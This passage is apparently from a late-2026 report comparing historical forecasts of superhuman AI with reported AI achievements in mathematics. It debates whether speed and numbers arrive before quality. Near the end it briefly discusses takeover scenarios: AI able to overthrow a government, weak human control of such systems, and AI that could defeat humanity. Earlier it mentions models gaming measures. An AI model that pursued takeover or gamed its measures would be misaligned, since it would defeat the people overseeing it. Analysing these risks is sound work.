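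The 50 percent standard is reasonable for work whose mistakes are quick to spot, but too generous when finding a mistake takes as long as doing the work, as it often does when judging an experiment or a research plan. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

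## What was expected of superhuman AI and what has been observed

By November 2026, AI could help prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, but METR's researchers still did not find the tests that models designed useful. Most well-known predictions of superhuman AI described more uniform abilities than this.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than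 not be built before the end of the twentieth century.

Good's date was wrong, and so far his order looks wrong too. In his account, the machine surpasses people at everything and then starts improving machines. METR thinks AI is probably already speeding up progress at Anthropic, though the models still do worse than people at plenty of other work.

A machine that was far better than people at designing AI, and mediocre at every other intellectual activity, could still set off the intelligence explosion Good described, so the unevenness of current models doesn't refute his argument. It isn't yet known whether each improvement will speed up the next by enough to count as an explosion.

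Good also considered the machines of his time faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but less imaginative, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. That division held up for decades, but it is hard to reconcile with the minimum spanning tree algorithm, where the people involved say the main ideas came from the model.

### Moravec's babies and freshmen

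The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to be uneven in ability. His 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* describes what happened when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only had to reason did their jobs about as well as college freshmen. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, often failed completely, and were much worse at this than a six-month-old child.

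Computers were even further ahead of people in arithmetic. In 1989 a computer calculated pi to more than a billion decimal places in a few months. William Shanks spent years on the longest calculation by hand, which he finished in 1873. It reached 707 decimal places, of which only the first 527 were correct.

Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has made brains extremely good at both, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people do it badly. Machines should therefore acquire the skills people find hard before the ones people find easy.

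Moravec's rule is probably the most successful of the old predictions. Robots still struggle in unstructured places, and visual mistakes caused most of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*. But models have improved a lot at perception and can now describe photographs and transcribe speech. The rule also does little to predict which kinds of intellectual work will be easy for models. Proving theorems is hard for people but has become much easier for models, while deciding whether a hypothesis deserves another week of work is hard for both.

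*Math 2.0*, by the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), explains the second kind of difference better. People can agree on whether a proof is correct, checking it requires no laboratory, and an enormous amount of relevant literature is available digitally. AI companies therefore put mathematics ahead of work that lacks one or more of these features. Tao calls the resulting performance "astounding in some directions, while inadequate in others", and says this holds even within mathematics, where most frontier problems remain unsolved after massive computation.

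### From the village idiot to Einstein

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they mostly compare themselves with one another. On a scale that starts with mice and chimpanzees, the village idiot and Einstein are at almost the same point. In his view, an AI could spend many years below the human range and then cross it so fast that hardly anyone would notice when it was average.

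Mathematics came close to this. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on an exam for strong high-school students. The Riemann proof came 26 months later. For a gifted student who takes that exam at 17, finishing a doctorate within ten years would be a good result.

Progress was slower in chess, where the program Mac Hack was already playing in amateur tournaments in 1967 but Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 1997. When AI goes quickly from amateur to top human level, the reason can be that the range of human ability is narrow or that developers were improving their machines very fast at the time. We can't tell which from progress in the 2020s, because AI companies have been multiplying their computing power every year.

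The bigger problem is that Yudkowsky's scale has only one dimension. Claude Fable 5.2 can't be placed on it, because the model would rank above Einstein on some tasks and below the village idiot on a task involving a picture of coffee mugs. His prediction looks right for mathematics and the ARC games, but it is untested for the kind of general mind he meant.

### Bostrom's takeoff and Hanson's emulations

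Bostrom didn't commit to an order in which speed, collective and quality superintelligence would arrive, but he argued that any one of them could eventually build the other two. He was firmer about pace. He thought that once machines reached human level, they would probably take between minutes and a few years to far surpass it, and were unlikely to take decades.

Testing that prediction requires a date when machines reached human level, but the date depends on the task. Machines passed people at arithmetic decades ago, matched professional forecasters in 2026, and still trail experienced people at some research. Without a clear starting point, the prediction remains undecided, and it may stay that way even if progress is very fast.

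Williams recalls Bostrom's story of an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing material to do it. Bostrom meant the story as a warning about goals, not a forecast about mathematics, but events happened in a different order. The machine in the story can take planets apart before it has the proof, whereas the real proof took about six weeks on ordinary chips.

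In a 2016 book, the economist Robin Hanson predicted that the first machines to match people would be emulations, or working copies of particular human brains. A typical emulation would run about a thousand times as fast as the original brain and have the same talents and habits. Employers would make enormous numbers of copies of a few hundred excellent workers. Under this prediction, machines would surpass people in speed and numbers but reason no better than the people they were copied from. Their abilities would also be as even as a person's, so a copied accountant could still do simple tasks such as counting mugs.

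Hanson expected ordinary AI software to take much longer than brain emulation. Experts he asked said that their fields had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in 20 years, which implies 200 to 400 years in total. That forecast was badly wrong, and nobody has emulated a human brain. His account of what copying does to an economy has been more accurate, because developers do train a model once and then run many copies of it. He also correctly predicted identical workers and some of the problems they cause.

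### The argument that imitation stops at human level

In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, some people working on AI strategy argued that language models would improve more slowly as they neared human ability. They reasoned that a model trained only to continue human text learns to write what a person would have written, mistakes included, so even perfect training would make it only as good as the people it imitates. They therefore thought it was a mistake to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far past the human range. They didn't think this limit applied to speed, since a company could run human-level work many times faster than people do it. They expected several years of large changes before anything stranger happened.

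One objection is that predicting a text can take more knowledge than its author had. A scientific paper may report the result of a year-long experiment in one sentence, and a perfect predictor would have to get that result right without the experiment. This means the ceiling is above human level in principle. But real networks are far from perfect predictors, so the objection doesn't show that models trained this way would have surpassed humans.

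The people making the argument also described two ways past the ceiling. One was software that splits up a problem and calls the model many times, and the other was further training towards something measurable. Developers did both, using harnesses for the first and reinforcement learning for the second. "Human level plus speed" is wrong about mathematics as a forecast of language models in 2026. It may well be right about imitation alone, and it still seems a fair description of how models perform on work that developers can't score automatically.

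### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described what he called powerful AI, which he summarised as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come as early as 2026, or take much longer. His description is specific enough to check item by item.

| What Amodei described | Record in late 2026 | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes in information and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed | Fable 5.2 writes 93 times as fast as a typist, but METR found agents only several times faster than people on whole tasks | Right for output, too high for whole tasks |
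| Millions of instances by about 2027 | Epoch AI's figures for one family of chips allow about 14 million with long inputs, across all owners | Probably right |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | The best models finish some tasks that take people a working week, but OpenAI's agents complete only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided | Partly right |
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, engineering and writing | True of some results in mathematics | Not yet |
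| Does anything a person can do on a computer, and does it better than the most capable people | GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6 percent of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0 | Not yet |

Amodei also wrote that the copies could all work together on one task. About 10,000 OpenAI agents did this on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

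The two rows where AI has not yet matched Amodei's picture both concern being better than people in nearly every area. His forecast period has not ended. He wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026), so the period runs until January 2028.

He did not think such a country would transform the world within days, because cells grow at their own pace and experiments often have to follow one another. But he did expect more intelligence to help substantially. In biology, he pointed out, the same few people tend to make the major discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and people could have made many of those discoveries years earlier. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

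From this he argued that the rate of major discoveries in biology could rise tenfold or more. That forecast covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so it is too early to judge. His list of limits does fit the order in which results have appeared, with results coming sooner in mathematics, where a proof doesn't require waiting for anything to grow.

### Ten abilities on one scale

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (October 2025) measured two existing AI systems, whereas the earlier writers described machines that didn't exist. They define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. They take ten broad abilities from the theory and give each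 10 points, so a system that matches a well-educated adult in all of them scores 100.

GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. The last column of the table updates those scores indirectly by comparing them with later models' results on other tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Later models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Little room left to improve |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | At the maximum |
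| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | At the maximum, and far beyond it in reality |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Probably overtaken, given 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Unclear, because most of the points involve sound, images or video |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Agents keep notes, but the weights don't change |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 | Fewer false answers, though still many |
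| Vision | 0 | 4 | Probably better, but the main source of errors on easy questions |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Unclear |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Unclear |

The mathematics row shows that the scale has an upper limit. GPT-5 already had full marks in 2025, when it was nowhere near proving the Riemann hypothesis, because the test covers only what a well-educated adult can do. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit deliberately, to measure human-level ability in one person rather than the combined skills of everyone. Their score can therefore show where a model falls short of a well-educated adult, but it can't measure how far a model exceeds that level.

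Models' advantage over humans is as uneven in speed as it is in intelligence. Both models scored 3 out of 10 in the speed row, even though models write dozens of times as fast as people. The speed test has ten parts, and only a few, such as reading, writing and arithmetic, suit a language model. The others include reacting to a signal, moving a pointer and scanning a picture for a target. A model that takes almost four minutes to start answering would do very badly on reaction time.

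GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's, but speed and the two long-term memory abilities didn't improve at all. Those three account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 was missing. Unless developers find a way to raise those three scores, it is a poor forecast to assume that totals will keep rising by 15 points a year and reach 100 in the middle of 2028.

Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. An employer who needed someone to learn a job over a year would care far more about storing memories than about hearing, and might reasonably consider a zero in memory storage disqualifying. The test also leaves out physical skill, where the gap Moravec described was widest.

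### Forecasts of the Riemann hypothesis

Forecasters had much more to go on than Good or Hanson, and they still missed by years.

| When | Forecaster | Forecast for a proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About November 2025 | Metaculus, a question with 21 forecasters | December 2059 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, a separate question | 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | 2050, with help from AI |
| Days before 20 November 2026 | Metaculus, the same separate question | 2035 |

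*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports the last two. Tao's was a spoken guess, so it should count for less than a considered forecast. It is still striking because Tao had spent the month explaining how well mathematics suits AI.

Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts, did no better. Williams reports that they gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of 2026. Claude was further off in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. It gave a 0.05 percent chance of success within 40 days and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. It later listed its mistakes, the largest being that it hadn't treated the question itself as a hint that someone might already have a proof.

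Longer-range forecasts look less bad. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) surveyed 339 experts, and the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Problem by 2040. Both happened in 2026, so the experts were right that this was more likely than not, and their error was mostly in the timing.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median answer of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. The question requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the Riemann result doesn't settle it.

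### What a missed forecast can show

A central estimate of 2035 doesn't mean that forecasters thought a proof in 2026 was impossible. If the chance of a proof is the same every year, and there is a 50 percent chance of one within nine years, then:

chance per year = 1 − 0.5^(1/9) ≈ 7.4 percent

Events with a 7 percent chance happen regularly. Mowshowitz adds that many people on Metaculus rarely update their forecasts, so the real expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. The same constant rate gives about 0.8 percent for a period of 40 days, which is more than Claude considered reasonable. Claude was judging one particular effort, however, so the two numbers refer to slightly different events.

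A single surprise should still change some people's views. Suppose someone thought the event's true chance was equally likely to be 10 percent, as the superforecasters estimated, or 50 percent. After the event, they should consider the 50 percent estimate five times as likely to be right, which gives it a probability of 83 percent and the superforecasters' estimate 17 percent.

Forecasters have consistently underestimated AI progress in mathematics. AI reached a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts had put it at 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

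Such examples can mislead, though, because surprises are easy to remember. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions with known answers. If forecasters correctly gave each of 38 events a 2.3 percent chance, about one would still happen. Over a longer period, forecasters have also expected progress too soon, as Good did when he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

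Forecasters can also overcorrect. Mowshowitz reports that in the week after the Riemann announcement, a prediction market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought 5 percent had been too low but 50 percent was an overreaction.

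When forecasters are wrong about when AI will solve a problem, it is also unclear whether they misjudged the AI or the problem. The problem may have been easier than everyone thought, and there is a little evidence for this. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready. If the proof works, a person could also have proved the hypothesis in 2026.

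Häggström considers the "easier than expected" reply mostly wishful thinking, and quotes an answer from Nate Soares, who has long warned about advanced AI. Soares accepts that the problem may have been easier than it looked, but says that much more efficient ways to build AI may also be easier to find than they look. That is a fair warning about overconfidence, but it isn't evidence that such methods exist, because we can infer little about one problem from an unrelated one turning out to be easy.

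Expectations were wrong about both when an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis and what else it would be able to do. In 2024, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would be the least of anyone's problems by then. Like others who treated such a proof as a warning sign, he seems to have assumed that the system would also have most other abilities. The model that proved it, years earlier than expected, lacked many of them.

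## The argument that speed and numbers come before quality

If an advanced AI's abilities don't all arrive together, they must come in some order, and one common view is that speed and numbers come first. The argument has four premises:

1. Models reach roughly expert level on a wide range of work.
2. They already exceed people in speed and in the number of copies.
3. Speed and numbers add up to more than any human organisation can do.
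4. No single instance thinks better than the best humans.

Superintelligence therefore arrives first in its speed and collective forms, and as quality later, if at all.

Genewein and colleagues support a version of this argument. They imagine millions or billions of human-level AI instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than before, and find it hard to argue that together these wouldn't be a superintelligence. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that intelligence will grow like a city, with many people and AI systems working together rather than "a single mind ascending."

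If all four premises were true today, superintelligence would already exist in two of its forms. Anyone who accepts the argument but thinks superintelligence is still to come is therefore predicting that AI systems will outdo whole organisations before any single instance outthinks the best people.

### Expert level on a wide range of work

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks current models are still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, but it can't replace Patel's video editor. Patel estimates that information technology makes up 1 percent of the economy, and well-scoped coding tasks are a small part of that.

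Part of the disagreement is about whether to count tasks or jobs. Suppose an editor's job consists of 20 kinds of task, and a model does 19 of them at expert level but can't tell which parts of a conversation are boring. The model can do 95 percent of the tasks, but Patel still needs an editor.

Agents in a group might make up for skills the others lack. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this possibility "patchwork AGI". In its example, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a coordinating agent turns the results into a financial report that none of them could have produced alone.

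This works only if some agent has the missing skill. If a model judges video poorly, so will all its copies. Tomašev and colleagues also allow people to fill the gaps, and still count the result as a weaker kind of patchwork AGI if the AI agents set the goals and give people only narrow tasks. In most current work with AI, people set the goals and give the AI narrow tasks. The premise is reasonable for a long list of separate tasks, but not yet for most whole jobs.

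### Faster and more numerous

This is the safest premise, though the raw figures exaggerate the advantage. Agents are only several times faster than people on whole tasks, and estimates of how many human workers the copies could match are very uncertain.

The advantage is also growing quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on computing power grows 2.5-fold, and AI methods become three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives about 11-fold annual growth in what AI companies can do with their chips, which the researchers round down to tenfold.

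Even if spending stopped growing, they would expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years and less than $1,000 after ten. A proof that takes $3 million of computing would cost about $3,000 after five years.

The number of copies may grow more slowly than this, because better models may need much more computing power and companies may use new chips for research instead of running more copies. But the cost of running existing models is falling, so the premise doesn't depend on further improvement in reasoning.

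### More than any human organisation

Numbers help with work that a team can divide, and speed helps with steps that must be done in order, so each makes up for a weakness of the other. Neither helps much when the work has to wait for events in the outside world.

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, and to do it perhaps ten times as fast, which leaves it one year. By Amdahl's law, if the experts spent more than one of their ten years waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, the superintelligence would miss that deadline even if its thinking took no time. It could succeed only by finding a way to need fewer experiments.

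People can also be the bottleneck. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on a study of coding agents. The study found that companies produced more code but no more finished software, because human review absorbed the time saved. A company could have models do the reviewing, but only if it trusted their judgment. Adding copies doesn't improve that judgment, so removing this bottleneck requires better reasoning or an automatic check.

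Running more copies of a model is also a poor substitute for knowing which options to search. If each step of a problem offers 30 options, a million times as many copies can search only about four steps further, because four steps give 30^4, or 810,000, possible sequences. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails on nearly all realistic problems, including chess, and that progress has come from searching more selectively.

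Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an undated essay from the time of GPT-4, argues that a million copies of Einstein working on one project would achieve more than one Einstein, but would eventually spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results.

Human organisations have these problems too, and they have others that copies can avoid. An AI chief executive could talk to every worker directly, so a large group would need fewer layers of management. If everyone depends on one member's expertise, the company can copy that member.

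Automation can also reduce the wait for experiments. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an early-2026 essay republished by Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith describes a system that connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested 6,000 combinations per round. A researcher who tests 20 to 30 in a good month would need 17 to 25 years for one round. The project cut the cost of producing protein by 40 percent, a valuable but fairly modest return on so many tests.

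*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that the way a group of agents is organised matters as well as its diversity, because a cautious manager agent could suppress a wild hypothesis before the others had a chance to develop it. It suggests using separate groups that review or try to reproduce one another's results.

The first Fermat run is still the best evidence for the premise, but Lean checked every step of that work. A hospital would be a much harder test. So far, the premise looks right only for work that a team can divide and a computer can check.

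### No instance better than the best people

The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against this premise, especially the minimum spanning tree algorithm and Claude's part in the Riemann proof.

A defender of the premise can answer that ordinary reasoning might produce the same results if it were done very fast or by many instances. *Second Thoughts* retells a story that shows how hard it can be to tell the difference.

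Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour. A fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. How far does it fly? The quick way is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. The slow way is to add up its trips, each a fifth as long as the one before:

12 + 12/5 + 12/25 + … = 15 miles

Someone supposedly put the puzzle to the mathematician John von Neumann, who answered at once. The questioner took the quick answer as a sign that he had seen the trick, but von Neumann said he had simply summed the series.

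Judging a system only by its answers can lead to the same mistake. It may be unclear whether the system is one mind or many. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when a group counts as a single agent, and gives the example of an improvising jazz ensemble, which can work as a unit without a leader. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a system with the best that a large group of people could do, whether through one brilliant member or a team. This comparison is sensible for deciding whether superintelligence exists, but it can't establish which form came first.

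Knowing how much thinking a system did would help show whether speed and numbers explain its success. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens for an eight-hour day of human thought comes to about 2.4 billion tokens over a 40-year career. If a model uses far fewer tokens than that to solve a problem on which several specialists have spent their careers, speed and numbers are a poor explanation for its success.

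GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture in an hour. OpenAI hasn't said how many instances it used, but even a thousand writing 103 tokens per second would have produced only about 370 million tokens, less than a sixth of what a person thinks in a career. People think in ways that words don't capture, and the problem may have happened to suit the model. Still, the result is hard to explain without some advantage in quality, at least in mathematics.

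### Already here, not yet, or never

Smith accepts that models reason about as well as a fairly smart person, but concludes that superintelligence has already arrived. In his view, computers have had superhuman speed and memory for decades, and language models added the human-level language and pattern recognition that computers lacked. The combination can read an entire scientific literature in minutes, which no person can do.

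He doesn't think the remaining weaknesses matter much, because people's abilities are uneven too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and rabbits are better at telling sounds apart, but nobody concludes from this that people aren't intelligent.

Readers of the essay on Smith's blog, Noahpinion, disputed the word "superintelligence". One argued that it normally means general ability above the human level, so it doesn't fit a system well below that level at many common-sense tasks. A physicist who agreed with Smith still found that GPT-5.2 needed close supervision. Another reader asked why the physicist had to work on the project at all if the model was superintelligent.

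Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses the stricter meaning, a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. By that definition, or the even stricter one used by Genewein and colleagues, no superintelligence exists yet in any form. Much of this dispute is about what the word means, but the last reader's question is a good test of Smith's claim, because a collective superintelligence should be able to finish a project without a physicist supervising it.

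AI may also never reach the quality form in some kinds of work. In a later post on Noahpinion, Smith quotes Chollet, who thinks intelligence has an upper limit and compares improving it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further work makes little difference.

Smith also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that many real tasks involve so much chance that trained people are already close to the best possible performance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The statistical tie on Metaculus fits their prediction, but it would also fit if bots were just now overtaking people. AI's success in mathematics doesn't count against their argument, because chance plays no part in whether a theorem is true.

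Smith expects large gains from AI even if it never reasons much better than people. For example, the German company Zeiss makes exceptionally smooth mirrors using a vast number of small tricks, and no employee knows them all. If a company recorded its workers with sensors, a model could combine such tricks and suggest improvements. Doing this would depend more on handling a lot of data than on being cleverer than the employees.

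### Several gains at once, or quality where a computer can check

Second Thoughts predicts an intermediate stage in which AI modestly exceeds people at almost all economically important tasks. It argues that skill compounds. If a better programmer finds a plan with half as many steps and finishes each step in half the time, the project takes a quarter as long. If another layer of planning halves the work again, it takes an eighth as long.

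A small gain in quality can therefore produce a large gain in speed. AI workers would also have advantages that have little to do with intelligence, such as never getting tired. This is a good reason to doubt that the three forms must arrive one after another.

But the essay also predicted that complex and novel tasks would be among the last that AI could do. A model contributed to proving the Riemann hypothesis before one could replace a video editor, so the gains have been much more uneven than Second Thoughts predicted.

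Patel's view fits that record better. AI exceeds people first where computers can check the results, and Patel thinks AI research is largely work of that kind. Patel expects that once models are good at AI research, they will make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The resulting systems would be general in the way people are, and would then quickly become better than people at everything.

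Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the work in building such systems is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answered with several possible measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also paid for a study of progress in the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026. Better data accounted for more of the progress than better model designs, but most of the data improvements came from filtering text and generating more of it, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

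That answers part of Wu's objection, since researchers already measure how well models predict unseen text. The video-game measure is less convincing, because a model can evidently do very well on a sensible measure of general ability without having much of it. GPT-6.2 Astra already has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, yet Patel still considers models worse than people at almost everything.

### What forecasters expect

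Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI research to be the turning point. They work with the AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. They all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

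The biggest influence on Lifland and colleagues was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, together with METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 2^0.8.

METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which the same conversion turns into 1.2 to 2.4. In one calculation, the group assumes that AI's contribution was already 1.2 in May, so at the low end of the range, AI would have added almost nothing more since then.

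The group used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research gain from each point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
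| Use the group's full model, keeping only the cases that fit the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

Research taste is roughly the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, so the first method tracks quality rather than numbers. In the full model's median case, AI already matches a median researcher's taste in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the NeurIPS experiment, where agents abandoned good ideas too early, although newer models may do better.

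The group's view has also changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of their scenario's pace. By July they had raised this to about 75 percent, and in November the group put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. The November figure measures something different, so it doesn't contradict the earlier ones. But the group's model had given it less than a 4 percent chance, and the group couldn't establish why the model was wrong.

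Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Erdil and Kokotajlo why they disagree. They differ mainly over how likely a "software-only singularity" is, in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips, and each improvement helps it find the next. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent.

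A simplified calculation shows why they can accept the same figure for the current pace and still disagree. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and call the amount that once took a year one unit. The time needed for the next ten units depends on how much each unit speeds up the next:

| Effect of each unit on the pace | Time for ten units |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5 years |
| 10 percent faster | 3 years 5 months |
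| Twice as fast | 12 months |

METR's estimate describes the current pace, but the forecast depends mostly on which row is closest to the truth.

Erdil expects more change in the near future than a median of 2040 might suggest. According to Patel, Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. If the explosion and full automation were the same event, the chance would be about 10 percent a year until 2029 and less than 4 percent a year from then to 2040. For 2027, Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

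### What the order would change

If speed and numbers come before quality, research should accelerate most where a problem can be split into many small ones. Smith quotes Tao's description of going through a thousand problems, trying 20 techniques on each and collecting the easy results. Slow experiments would still limit progress elsewhere.

If quality comes first in AI research, the gain could be much larger, but Second Thoughts leaves open whether it would be a factor of three or a thousand. The low figure applies if each advance needs a long series of experiments, and the high one if people routinely miss breakthroughs they already have the data to find. OpenAI's October proof of the weaker Riemann hypothesis, which combined well-known ideas, suggests that people do miss such breakthroughs in mathematics. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that very fast research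 could bring new weapons and medicines before governments have agreed on rules for them.

The order also affects how well people can follow the work. With speed and numbers, the main obstacle is volume. The second Fermat team wrote about 2 billion tokens, which would take a person more than 50 years to read full-time at 238 words per minute. But a person could still choose any part and understand it. Tomašev and colleagues add that when many agents contribute to a result, it is hard to tell which one was responsible for a mistake.

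If a model reasons better than people do, a single step of its work may be too hard for them to understand. Shortening the work, as Anthropic did with the Riemann proof, then helps less. Smith also imagines "cloud laws", patterns so complex that a model can use them but nobody can state them, so even a patient expert would have no explanation to study.

If AI gains speed and numbers before quality, people could practise managing AI that is no smarter than they are, which seems safer. Second Thoughts expected this stage to last for years, if not decades. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that a group of agents could become generally capable without anyone noticing, perhaps because someone introduced a better program for coordinating them. They suggest watching for groups that routinely complete tasks none of their members can do alone.

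The stage could also be short, because the copies can work on AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also argued that people might have little chance of controlling such a system even if it had been trained entirely inside a data centre. An AI's failures at everyday work are therefore weak evidence that there is plenty of time.

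Smith would watch for three developments rather than for better reasoning: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and AI control of every step in producing more AI. He bets that today's AI could already defeat humanity if it had all three. He admits he may be wrong, but robots and chip factories are at least easier to count than intelligence is to measure.
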